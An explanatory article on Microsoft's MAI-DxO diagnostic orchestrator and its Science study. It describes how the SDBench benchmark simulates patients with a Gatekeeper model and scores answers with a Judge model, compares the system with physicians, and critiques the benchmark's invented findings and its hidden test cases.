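# Microsoft's MAI-DxO and the October 2026 Science study of AI diagnosis

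## What did Microsoft publish, and what is sequential diagnosis?

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is software that makes a language model work through a medical case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before it names a disease. Fifteen Microsoft researchers published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026. On 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more ordinary emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The researchers simulated every case from written records, without involving patients, so the scores measure diagnostic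 accuracy, not patient outcomes.

*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, points out that Microsoft tested only generalist physicians, while cases as hard as the NEJM ones usually go to specialists or to a team from several departments.

### The terms

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Its training text includes a lot of medicine, so it can discuss diseases and tests even though nobody wrote medical rules into it. An orchestrator is ordinary software that directs one or more language models through a fixed procedure without changing the models.

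A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, ranked by likelihood. Physicians need such a list because most symptoms have several possible causes. A cough may mean a cold, bronchitis, pneumonia or a much more serious disease, and each new finding changes the ranking.

A generalist is a doctor in primary care, general hospital medicine or a similar field, who sees patients with all kinds of complaints. A specialist knows one area in depth. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the Microsoft study, gives the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer. The primary care physician forms the first suspicions and refers the patient to an oncologist, who runs the advanced tests needed to make the diagnosis. A generalist would not normally run those tests.

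The NEJM cases come from clinicopathological conferences. In these teaching sessions, a physician receives a puzzling patient's history, reasons aloud to colleagues towards a diagnosis, and then hears the answer, often from a pathologist who has examined the tissue. The journal prints the sessions as *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn whose tumour produced an active hormone-like substance. Editors pick the cases because they are hard and instructive, which is one reason to expect low scores from any single doctor.

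### Choosing what to find out

Sequential diagnosis means reaching a diagnosis by choosing questions and tests one after another, starting from little information. A patient comes in with a complaint, and the physician decides what to ask, what to look for in the examination, which tests to order and when to stop. This takes medical knowledge, as well as judgment about which missing information would help most, whether getting it is worth the cost and the burden on the patient, and how much certainty is enough.

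*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, retells an example from the *Science* paper. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted the case first, with only a short plain prompt. It concentrated on nerve disease, ordered one test after another, and ended with an explanation that combined several factors and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's earlier gastric bypass, which can reduce the absorption of nutrients, and a diet with very little fruit. It ordered a blood test for vitamin C, which confirmed scurvy.

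Scurvy is not an obscure disease. A medical student who read about the bleeding gums, the bypass and the missing fruit in a single paragraph would have a good chance of naming it. The hard part is getting those facts into the same paragraph, when the weak legs and the falls offer a plausible route to somewhere else. (This is one case, and the researchers chose it, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.)

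### What earlier tests left out

Most evaluations of medical AI have not required the model to choose which questions to ask or which tests to run. Existing medical models typically take in all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once and then produce a diagnosis, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026). Somebody has therefore already made those choices, and the information the model receives often includes the decisive result.

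Multiple-choice questions make diagnosis even easier because they list the right answer. A model that would never have suggested scurvy on its own can pick it from five options. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that AI now gets full marks on such questions, but that no patient ever came to see him with a nice summary.

King's remark about full marks was only a slight exaggeration. In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for clinicians, scored 100% on MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that this was the first perfect score on the test. Once a model has scored 100%, the test can't show whether a later model is better. MedQA also doesn't measure whether a model can gather evidence.

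Nori and colleagues name three faults that the older format can hide because it consists of one question and one answer. A model may settle on a diagnosis too early, order tests indiscriminately, or stick to its first idea despite new evidence against it, which doctors call anchoring.

Harder cases alone do not fix this. Researchers, including the team behind Google's medical conversation system AMIE, had already tested AI on NEJM conference cases. But they condensed each case into a single prompt and asked the model for its ten most likely diagnoses. Nori and colleagues credit a 2024 study by Li and colleagues with testing whether models can gather information. That study started from exam questions a few sentences long, whereas an NEJM case runs to several pages. The models in Li's study could question the patient but could not order tests. The Microsoft benchmark allows both and puts a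 price on the tests.

### An idea from the 1960s

The idea of a computer that chooses which diagnostic tests to run is almost sixty years old. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted described diagnosis as a problem in probability. *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools*, a recent review, credits their work with opening the way to diagnosis by computer. Nine years later Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, presented a program that diagnosed one step at a time. It combined a store of medical knowledge, a function that used that knowledge to interpret signs and symptoms, and a function that repeatedly recalculated the value of each remaining test. The program weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of more testing and the value of what the testing might reveal. Borst, a medical informatics researcher in Geneva, later described the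 result as a loop of evaluating, testing and evaluating again until it was time to stop.

A made-up example gives the flavour of the calculation. A patient has either disease A, with a probability of 70%, or disease B, with a probability of 30%. A physician who stops here and diagnoses A will be wrong 30% of the time. Now suppose there is a blood test that comes back positive in 90% of people with B and in 10% of people with A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of B after a positive result:

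P(B | positive) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

After a negative result, the chance of B drops to about 0.05. A physician who diagnoses B on a positive result and A on a negative one will be wrong only 10% of the time. If a wrong diagnosis causes $10,000 of harm, the test prevents $2,000 of harm on average, so it is worth ordering at $500 but not at $3,000. A test that came back positive equally often in both diseases would prevent no harm, even if it seemed relevant.

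The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Pathfinder, a 1980s system that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, shows how much work that took. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) reports that more than 60 diseases can invade a lymph node, and cites studies in which non-specialists disagreed with the experts as much as half the time. No one could fill in a table with a probability for every combination of findings because, as Heckerman (2023) explains in *Heckerthoughts*, N yes-or-no findings produce 2^N combinations. Twelve findings produce 4,096 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million.

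Pathfinder instead used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which diseases and findings depend on which others, so an expert had to give probabilities only for those connections. This greatly reduced the work, but according to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013), the designer still had to get every variable, connection and probability from an expert. Pathfinder's expert, Bharat Nathwani, was comfortable giving probabilities, and the system covered a single organ. It also assumed that each patient had exactly one of the diseases on its list. Extending this to all of medicine would have meant finding a specialist in every field with enough patience and numeracy, then keeping all the probability tables up to date. Nori and colleagues say this bottleneck kept such systems from spreading, although several performed at an expert's level. One of those colleagues, Eric Horvitz, had worked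 on AI for pathology in the 1980s.

A language model avoids the bottleneck because it learns medical knowledge from text, but it does not reliably choose tests with the discipline of the 1968 program. When Nori and colleagues read through cases from their 2025 experiments, they found that OpenAI's o3, given a plain prompt, tended to order tests that looked reasonable for the candidate diseases rather than the tests that would best tell those diseases apart for the money. MAI-DxO tries to restore that discipline by ranking the possible diseases and choosing tests deliberately in every round. The probabilities, however, are now the model's own estimates rather than figures supplied by a specialist.

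### From preprint to *Science*

Microsoft first released the work in June 2025 as a preprint, a paper posted before journal review. *Science* received the manuscript on 4 April 2026, accepted it on 10 August and published it on 22 October. The study grew between the two versions but kept the same title, and articles about the 2025 version, which give different numbers, are still in circulation.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, October 2026 |
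|---|---|---|
| Cases | 304 NEJM cases | 304 NEJM cases and 325 emergency cases |
| Physicians | Without reference materials | With and without reference materials |
| Main underlying model | o3 | GPT-5, with a repeat on GPT-5.5 |
| MAI-DxO on NEJM cases | 80%, or 85.5% at its most accurate setting | 83% |
| Physicians on NEJM cases | 20% | 22% without references, 36% with them |

Two of the additions address weaknesses acknowledged in the preprint. In 2025 the physicians could not use search engines, because the NEJM cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But real doctors look things up all the time. Allowing the physicians to use reference materials reduced MAI-DxO's advantage from four times their accuracy, the preprint's headline result, to a little over twice.

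Every NEJM patient has a serious and medically interesting condition, so the preprint could not show whether the system's advantage would carry over to everyday complaints. To address this, the researchers built the emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital emergency records with the patients' identities removed. These cases are much closer to a normal day's work, though they are still simulations.

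Comparing the two versions' scores is risky because the model changed. The earlier 85.5% came from o3 in an arrangement where several simulated panels of doctors worked on the same case and another panel chose among their answers, so the later 83% does not show that the same system got worse.

The researchers call the system DxO, for Diagnostic Orchestrator, in *Science*, while Microsoft's announcements call it MAI-DxO, where MAI stands for Microsoft AI. It is an orchestrator that works with existing AI models, not a medical model that Microsoft trained. The company tested it on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Nori and colleagues call the design model-agnostic, meaning that a hospital could swap in a better model without rebuilding the rest.

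Each score therefore measures the orchestrator and its underlying model together. IT之家 reports that the study's data show much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, with the orchestrator adding to it.

Microsoft has also released the benchmark's code, so outsiders can test other models on it. The cases are harder to get. According to *SDBench*, the project's web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the NEJM set requires a licence from the journal, and the emergency set is open only to people who complete training and sign a data use agreement. Anyone else can try the benchmark on five invented cases that come with the code.

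## How does the benchmark turn a published case into a simulated patient?

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, runs each case as a text conversation between a player, either a physician or an AI system, and a language model called the Gatekeeper. The Gatekeeper has the complete case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. Once the player names a disease, another language model, the Judge, scores the answer against the published diagnosis. The 2025 preprint describes the rules and the checks on them most fully, and 字母榜 describes the same procedure for the *Science* version.

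### One encounter

Nori and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the case of a 29-year-old woman. At the start, the player learns only that she is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and that antimicrobial drugs have not helped.

The player can now ask about her history or physical examination findings, in ordinary words and with several questions at once, or order a test, scan or procedure by name. The Gatekeeper replies, and the player chooses again. The player can also commit to a diagnosis, which ends the encounter with no second attempt. In the example run of the woman's case, the player starts with broad questions and narrows them until a cancer looks likely, then settles the diagnosis with imaging, a biopsy and specialist studies. The prices of tests and visits discourage players from ordering everything.

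Some openings reveal more than hers. One patient is a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. Another is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose opening also mentions thickened tissue deep in the abdomen, in the middle of the chest and around the heart. A scan must have shown that thickening, so part of the investigation is done before the player begins.

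Physicians and AI systems used the same Gatekeeper, but physicians made one request at a time in a chat window, while an AI system could send several in a single turn. MAI-DxO's instructions capped each turn at five questions or three tests. This difference probably had little effect on accuracy, although physicians could react to each answer before choosing the next step. When the researchers tested the o3 version of MAI-DxO on 56 cases, it got 83.9% right both when it batched requests and when it made them one at a time.

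### The Gatekeeper's rules

In the preprint, the Gatekeeper was o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its case file included the final diagnosis, so a reply could accidentally reveal it. Physicians wrote rules to prevent this. In general, the Gatekeeper should provide only what a real clinician could learn from that question or test.

If the player asks whether the 29-year-old has cancer, the Gatekeeper should refuse, because that is a request for a diagnosis. It should also politely refuse a request for "blood work", which is too vague. If the player orders a complete blood count, the Gatekeeper should give the numbers without saying that they look worrying, since interpreting them is the player's job. It also withholds scans until the player orders them. The strictest rule covers pathognomonic findings, which occur in only one disease. The player gets such a finding only by ordering the exact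 test that would reveal it.

The simulated patient replies in clinical language. When MAI-DxO asked the breathless 63-year-old to describe her main problems in her own words, the reply listed orthopnea, postprandial nausea, polydipsia and polyuria. Real patients say that they can't breathe lying down, feel sick after meals and are always thirsty, and the physician has to translate this into clinical terms. Scans also arrive as written descriptions, so a radiologist has already interpreted the images. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the task to extracting information from a medical record. They did not try to measure empathy or bedside manner.

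The researchers had a panel of physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies to check whether it followed its rules. The reviewers looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the results, and pathognomonic findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies, or 1.6%, as potentially problematic. They then discussed those eight as a group and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

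That is a good result, but an encounter contains many replies, so even a rare leak could matter. If the 508 replies were a fair sample, a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of clean trials) gives a plausible upper limit of about 0.6% per reply. Physicians in the preprint made about 14 requests per case, so at that limit roughly 8% of their encounters would contain a leak. The true rate could easily be zero, and a leak would help physicians as well as AI systems.

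In the preprint's transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case, at least one of the Gatekeeper's replies seems to reveal more than the rules allow. MAI-DxO asked whether she had had any scans in the past few months, and the Gatekeeper returned the findings of two CT scans and an MRI. Any sensible doctor would ask about earlier scans, but by the dates in the reply, the MRI was only about a day old, so it was probably part of the hospital's own effort to solve the case. MAI-DxO got the MRI findings just by asking a question, and a physician who thought to ask could have done the same.

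### Why the Gatekeeper invents findings

A journal article reports the tests that the patient's doctors ran, but in early trials a significant share of players' requests concerned details that the published case did not contain. The Gatekeeper at first answered these requests with "Not Available". Because the article included the findings that mattered to its story, this answer suggested that the player was on the wrong track. It also discouraged players from pursuing reasonable routes to the diagnosis that the original doctors had happened not to take.

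The researchers therefore changed the Gatekeeper so that it makes up a realistic result whenever the file has none. The result must fit the rest of the case, and the player cannot tell that it is invented. Nori and colleagues still describe this arrangement on the project's 2026 web page.

In the 63-year-old's case, 12 of the Gatekeeper's 21 replies were synthetic, or invented. The journal published the case on 26 June 2025, and the researchers ran MAI-DxO on it the same day. Their transcript marks each reply as real or synthetic, but players never see these marks.

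The woman had Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the bones and other tissues. Before any tests, MAI-DxO ranked it second, behind IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can also thicken tissue around the kidneys and the aorta. It ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The Gatekeeper invented a normal result, and MAI-DxO then ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first. It went on to order a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene.

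The Gatekeeper also invented the biopsy report and the X-rays, and only the positive BRAF result came from the journal. The biopsy report described foamy cells with the staining pattern that MAI-DxO had just named as proof of Erdheim-Chester disease. The X-rays showed the symmetrical hardening of the bones that MAI-DxO had called highly suggestive.

MAI-DxO still got the right answer, and the genuine BRAF result supports it. The invented findings are also plausible, since a doctor would expect to see them in someone with this disease. But in real patients, a biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue, and some patients lack the classic signs of their disease. The Gatekeeper is meant to return what a test would probably have found. If a sign appears in 90% of patients with a disease and the Gatekeeper always returns the likelier result, the sign will appear in 100% of simulated patients with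 that disease.

This would make invented tests more reliable than real ones. In the earlier calculation with diseases A and B, a physician who relied on the blood test still misdiagnosed 10% of patients. If the test always came back as expected, the error rate would be zero. Players who know which confirmatory test to order benefit most, and a system with broad knowledge of rare diseases is well placed to do that. The preprint has no separate scores for cases that depended on invented findings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

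A more speculative concern is that a language model might recognise another model's textbook description more easily than a physician would. The benchmark uses o4-mini to invent findings such as biopsy reports, and the main 2025 experiments tested o3, which is from the same company. MAI-DxO also improved the scores of models from other developers, so the orchestrator's benefit does not seem to depend on the two models coming from the same company. But language models could still have an advantage over physicians, because they all learned from broadly similar text.

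The review of 508 replies does not resolve either concern. It included synthetic replies, but the reviewers were looking for leaks and other rule violations, so a synthetic biopsy report can pass and still be tidier than most real ones.

Even so, inventing findings was probably the better choice. With the old "Not Available" replies, a player could have ordered a dozen tests to see which ones the file contained. A fairer simulation might keep the invented findings but make some of them inconclusive or misleading, about as often as real tests are.

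### How the Judge scores an answer

Two physicians can give the same disease different names. Nori and colleagues give the example of "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". Endocarditis is an infection of the heart's inner lining, usually on the valves. The two physicians might treat the patient identically, but a program that looked for matching words could mark one of their diagnoses wrong.

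The Judge, which was OpenAI's o3 in the preprint, instead compares the medical content. It has the full case file and a scoring guide written by physicians. The guide covers the disease, its cause, its location in the body, how specific the answer is and whether anything is missing. The last column below gives made-up examples for a case whose published diagnosis is endocarditis caused by *Staphylococcus aureus*.

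| Score | Label | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect or clinically superior | The same disease, or a more specific version of it with nothing wrong or unrelated added | *Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis |
| 4 | Mostly correct | The right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly off; treatment stays largely the same | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | Partially correct | The right general category, with a major error that would change the tests or the outlook; or the right disease plus an unrelated one | Fungal endocarditis |
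| 2 | Largely incorrect | Only a superficial resemblance, which sends the investigation the wrong way | Heart failure of unknown cause |
| 1 | Completely incorrect | No meaningful overlap; acting on it would probably harm the patient | Kidney stones |

An answer counts as correct if it scores 4 or 5. The researchers chose this cutoff because a doctor acting on an answer that scored 4 would treat the patient largely the same way as one who had the full answer. At a score of 3, the mistake starts to affect care. The rule about unrelated diseases also stops a player from naming several candidates and hoping one is right.

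The cut-off is reasonable, but it turns a scale into pass or fail. A family doctor who suspects that the 29-year-old has a cancer of the throat but can't name the type could score a 3 and get no credit. In a clinic, that suspicion would be valuable because it would send the patient to the right specialist. The Judge also scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful investigation. EconoTimes notes, however, that SDBench records which evidence the AI system sought.

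### Does the Judge agree with physicians?

The researchers tested the Judge on 112 diagnoses from the 56 most recent cases. Half came from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from human players, with one human diagnosis picked at random for each case. Microsoft's in-house physicians graded all of them independently. The researchers then reduced each verdict to correct or incorrect and compared the physicians' verdicts with the Judge's.

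They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. This matters because two graders who both pass most answers will often agree even if neither reads them carefully. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Say that two graders each pass 85% of answers and agree on 93% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), which is about 0.73. So a kappa that looks middling can go with very high raw agreement.

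The Judge's agreement with the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on the AI diagnoses and 0.87 on the human ones. Its verdicts differed from theirs on five of the 112 answers. In four of those five, the physicians thought the Judge had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong.

An error rate of about 4% cannot explain a difference of 47 percentage points between MAI-DxO and physicians with reference materials, but it could affect which of two AI systems looks better when their scores are only a couple of points apart. Graders from outside Microsoft and a larger sample would have made the check more convincing. With only 56 answers in each group, one or two changed verdicts would move kappa noticeably.

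### The hidden cases

A language model might do well on a published case because it has already read the answer. The NEJM cases are behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some may have entered the models' training data. A less obvious risk is overfitting. The people who built MAI-DxO designed its instructions, and instructions adjusted to suit one set of cases may work less well on another.

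The researchers took 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025, so they could not leave out the ones that made the system look bad. They used the 248 older cases for validation, trying out and comparing designs. The development team could not see the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran nothing on them until the methods were final. The physicians in the preprint worked only on cases from this hidden set.

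MAI-DxO did about as well on the hidden cases as on the older ones, and the AI systems tended to do better on the hidden cases than on the whole collection. If they had been relying on remembered answers, they should have scored lower on the newer cases, so this is decent evidence against memorisation as the main explanation. It isn't conclusive, because only a majority of the 56 hidden cases appeared after the models' training data ended. A figure caption in the preprint describes the hidden set as "provably outside" the training data, which is a stronger claim than the main text makes. The set is also small. Each case is worth 1.8 percentage points, and a score of about 84% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

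The protection also weakens over time. Cases from 2024 and 2025 were new to most of the models in the preprint, but a model trained in 2026 could have read all of them. The project's web page now describes a training set for development, a validation set and a test set. The published results combine the validation and test sets. This makes the score less noisy, but it includes cases that developers may have used to compare designs, so it is weaker evidence against overfitting than a score on the hidden test cases alone.

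### What outsiders can now check

In 2025 the researchers were still exploring a public release. The code released with the *Science* paper includes the instructions for the Gatekeeper and the Judge, so outsiders can read the exact rules. By default, the player is GPT-5 with a plain prompt.

The five invented cases are only for trying out the software, and the project page warns against using them to report a model's diagnostic performance. Measuring that performance requires the restricted NEJM or emergency cases. The emergency cases come from the records of a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the database, which covers about 425,000 emergency department stays between 2011 and 2019.

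A fair comparison between two players also requires the same Gatekeeper and the same Judge, because a more generous version of either could raise the score without any improvement in diagnosis. With the release, researchers who have access to the cases can measure the Gatekeeper's effect by changing its instructions. For example, they could have it occasionally return an inconclusive biopsy and measure how much each player's accuracy falls.

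## How does MAI-DxO work through a case?

On SDBench, MAI-DxO starts from the same few sentences as the physicians and requests everything else from the Gatekeeper. Unlike a plain prompt, MAI-DxO requires the language model to write out a debate among five doctors before each request. The model plays all five doctors, and the debate has to end in a single decision.

The baseline model gets much less help. Its prompt in the preprint is a few lines long and gives it the role of diagnostic assistant, a format for marking questions, tests and diagnoses, and an instruction to gather enough information before answering. The prompt does not mention ranking diseases, doubting the first idea or saving money.

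### Five roles for one model

Nori and colleagues designed the roles with advice from physicians. They developed the system mostly on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, before running it on o3 and other models.

| Role | Job | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding | Losing sight of the alternatives |
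| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests a round that best separate the leading diseases | Ordering tests that cannot tell the candidates apart |
| Dr. Challenger | Argues against the favourite, points to evidence that does not fit, and proposes tests that could disprove it | Anchoring on an early idea |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little | Wasting money |
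| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent | Unusable orders and contradictions |

Dr. Checklist's job matters because the Gatekeeper refuses vague orders and the benchmark looks up each test's price by name, so a badly named test can waste a turn.

Lapid describes the system as a simulated panel of clinical experts, which is accurate as long as readers take "simulated" literally. The five roles share one model, whereas five human doctors would each have different training and past patients. If the model contains no information about a disease, none of the roles can suggest it.

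The roles can get the model to use knowledge it has but would not otherwise apply. For example, a model that can describe scurvy accurately may still fail to consider it while pursuing a theory about damaged nerves. An instruction to find evidence against that theory brings the model back to the patient's bleeding gums, which are a sign of scurvy.

Nori and colleagues suggest another reason the roles might help. After a language model's initial training on text, developers train it further for general use, which gives it habits that may not suit diagnosis. The roles may override these habits, which a plain prompt leaves in place. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

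The design seems to have changed little between the preprint and the *Science* paper. 字母榜 lists the same five roles for the 2026 version. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, also describes virtual doctors that propose diagnoses, look for weak points in them, choose the next question or test, and revise their conclusions.

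### From a new finding to a decision

When a test result comes back, Dr. Hypothesis updates the ranking of possible diseases. Dr. Test-Chooser then looks for tests that would distinguish between the leading ones. Dr. Challenger looks for findings that the top-ranked disease doesn't explain. Dr. Stewardship considers whether a cheaper test or a question to the patient would provide the same information, and Dr. Checklist checks the wording and the logic.

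Nori and colleagues call this exchange a "Chain of Debate". It ends when the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or name a disease. If the panel asks or orders something, the Gatekeeper's reply starts the next round.

The panel can make a diagnosis only when its certainty exceeds a threshold, which the preprint doesn't specify. A fixed threshold is cruder than the stopping rule in Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program, which weighed the risk of a wrong diagnosis against the cost of more testing. If the panel is 90% certain, the remaining possibility could be a harmless rash or a cancer, and a fixed threshold treats both cases the same. The model might consider how dangerous the alternative is during the debate, but the published description doesn't require it to.

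The debate can be very short. In the preprint's one full transcript, it is a few lines of a single message, with about one remark per role. Dr. Checklist works silently and never appears. The messages in which MAI-DxO questions the patient contain only the questions.

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, argue that orchestration makes an AI system easier to audit. The printed remarks help with this, because a doctor can see which disease the panel favoured and what it expected a test to show. But a language model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer, so the remarks only partly explain why the panel chose one test over another.

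### The five configurations

The researchers ran MAI-DxO in five configurations, which use the same procedure with different parts switched on or off. In the cheapest, called instant answer, the panel names a disease from the opening sentences alone. In the question-only configuration, the panel can interview the patient and ask about examination findings but can't order tests, so the only cost is one physician visit.

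The budgeted configuration allows tests but sets a spending limit and adds a budget tracker. The tracker is a separate language model call that runs after the panel chooses its tests and before the order goes to the Gatekeeper. It estimates the cost of the investigation so far and of each new test. The panel sees these estimates and can cancel any of the tests.

Suppose the limit is $2,500 and the panel has already spent $1,900. It now proposes an MRI scan and a blood test. The tracker estimates $1,400 for the scan and $60 for the blood test, which would bring the total to $3,360. The panel can stay within the limit by ordering only the blood test, for a total of $1,960. The blood test may make the scan unnecessary, or the panel may have to make a diagnosis without the evidence the scan would have provided. Antipov reports that tighter budgets in the 2026 study made the investigations much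 cheaper and slightly less accurate.

The unconstrained configuration has the full panel but no spending limit or cost tracker, so Dr. Stewardship has to rely on the model's general knowledge of which tests are expensive.

The ensemble is the most expensive configuration. Several unconstrained panels investigate the same case independently, and another panel chooses the best of their diagnoses. A language model can respond differently each time it runs, so one panel may pursue a mistaken idea that the others avoid. The benchmark adds up the cost of every test the panels ordered, counting duplicates once. In a hospital, one patient would have to undergo all the tests that several teams wanted, which is much harder to justify than running software several times.

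### A case from beginning to end

The preprint's full transcript covers the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, whose case Wood, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) published in the NEJM as *Case 18-2025*. MAI-DxO used three rounds of questions and two rounds of tests. The transcript labels the Gatekeeper's replies as real or synthetic, as follows.

| Round | Real replies | Invented replies |
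|---|---|---|
| 1. Symptoms and history | Main symptoms; how they developed; other symptoms | Medicines; past operations and procedures |
| 2. Background | Smoking, alcohol and drugs; family illnesses | Eye and mouth symptoms; joints and skin; work, travel and exposures |
| 3. Earlier medical findings | CT and MRI scans | Urine volume and the reason for one of her drugs; abdominal and back symptoms; past liver and kidney problems; lumps |
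| 4. Blood tests | Blood count and basic chemistry; two measures of inflammation | IgG4 |
| 5. Tissue and bone | BRAF mutation | Biopsy; X-rays of the leg bones |

Each label applies to a whole reply, so a reply marked synthetic may still contain facts from the article. The medication list, for example, is marked synthetic but includes desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine output. The drug fits the real reply in the same round, in which the woman had been very thirsty and passing a lot of urine for two months.

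In the third round, MAI-DxO asked why she was taking desmopressin, and the Gatekeeper replied that a specialist had confirmed central diabetes insipidus. This disorder is unrelated to blood sugar; the body lacks the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Erdheim-Chester disease can cause this condition by damaging the pituitary gland or the part of the brain just above it. The scans showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and along the aorta. The combination probably explains why such a rare disease reached second place on the list before MAI-DxO had ordered any tests.

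IgG4-related disease was still the leading diagnosis. This was reasonable because the disease thickens the same tissue and often affects the pancreas, part of which looked bulky on the scan. An infiltrating lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, ranked third. If the panel had been in the question-only configuration and had chosen IgG4-related disease at this point, it would have been wrong.

The debate over the blood tests was brief. Along with its ranking, Dr. Hypothesis proposed a decisive test, the level of the antibody IgG4, because the test is cheap and a marked rise would strongly support the leading diagnosis. Dr. Test-Chooser added a blood count, basic chemistry and two measures of inflammation, all from the same blood draw. Dr. Challenger pointed out that bone involvement could make Erdheim-Chester disease the leading diagnosis, but accepted that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper.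 Dr. Stewardship approved the tests.

The IgG4 level was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86. MAI-DxO then ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first, lymphoma second and IgG4-related disease third.

Bayes' rule shows why one normal result can reorder the whole list. It multiplies each disease's earlier probability by the chance of seeing the result in someone with that disease, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. The probabilities below are invented and are for a patient who has one of the three diseases.

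| Disease | Before the test | Chance of a normal IgG4 | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4-related disease | 50% | 30% | 0.150 | 24% |
| Erdheim-Chester disease | 30% | 95% | 0.285 | 46% |
| Lymphoma | 20% | 95% | 0.190 | 30% |

The products add up to 0.625, so the new probability of Erdheim-Chester disease is 0.285 / 0.625, or about 46%. IgG4-related disease drops from first to last but remains quite possible, because some people with it have normal IgG4 levels.

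A normal IgG4 level is equally likely in Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma, so Erdheim-Chester disease is still one and a half times as likely as lymphoma, as it was before the test. The next test has to distinguish between them. Suppose that X-rays of the leg bones show symmetrical hardening in 90% of people with Erdheim-Chester disease and in 5% of people with either of the other two diseases. If this patient's X-rays show it, the probability of Erdheim-Chester disease rises from 46% to about 94%.

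Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to approximate this calculation, but nothing in the transcript shows the model doing it. The summaries rank the three diseases without giving any probabilities. The model may just have recognised that a normal IgG4 makes IgG4-related disease less likely, as a doctor would without arithmetic. That was enough here, but it would be less reliable when several weak findings point in different directions, because the size of each probability then matters.

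MAI-DxO then chose the biopsy, the leg X-rays and the BRAF test, which could distinguish Erdheim-Chester disease from lymphoma. Dr. Challenger noted that the biopsy might point to lymphoma instead, and that the X-rays would still be useful because lymphoma seldom produces the same pattern in the bones. The biopsy order also included a stain for IgG4, so the panel had not entirely ruled out its earlier leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship approved the biopsy under what it called a "tissue-proof rule". The preprint doesn't explain this rule, which presumably requires a tissue sample before certain diagnoses.

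Starting with the X-rays might have cost less. Ordering all three tests together meant paying for the BRAF test before knowing whether the biopsy would justify it. On the 56 hidden cases, a version of MAI-DxO that made one request at a time spent about a fifth less per case with no loss of accuracy. The researchers kept the batches because clinicians who reviewed the set-up considered them more realistic. Batching can spare patients discomfort and waiting, and it suits how laboratories work.

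All three results supported Erdheim-Chester disease. The BRAF result, the only real one, came from stained histiocytes, so the woman's doctors must have taken a tissue sample too. The Gatekeeper may have had to invent a biopsy report because MAI-DxO asked for a different kind of sample, or one from a different part of the body.

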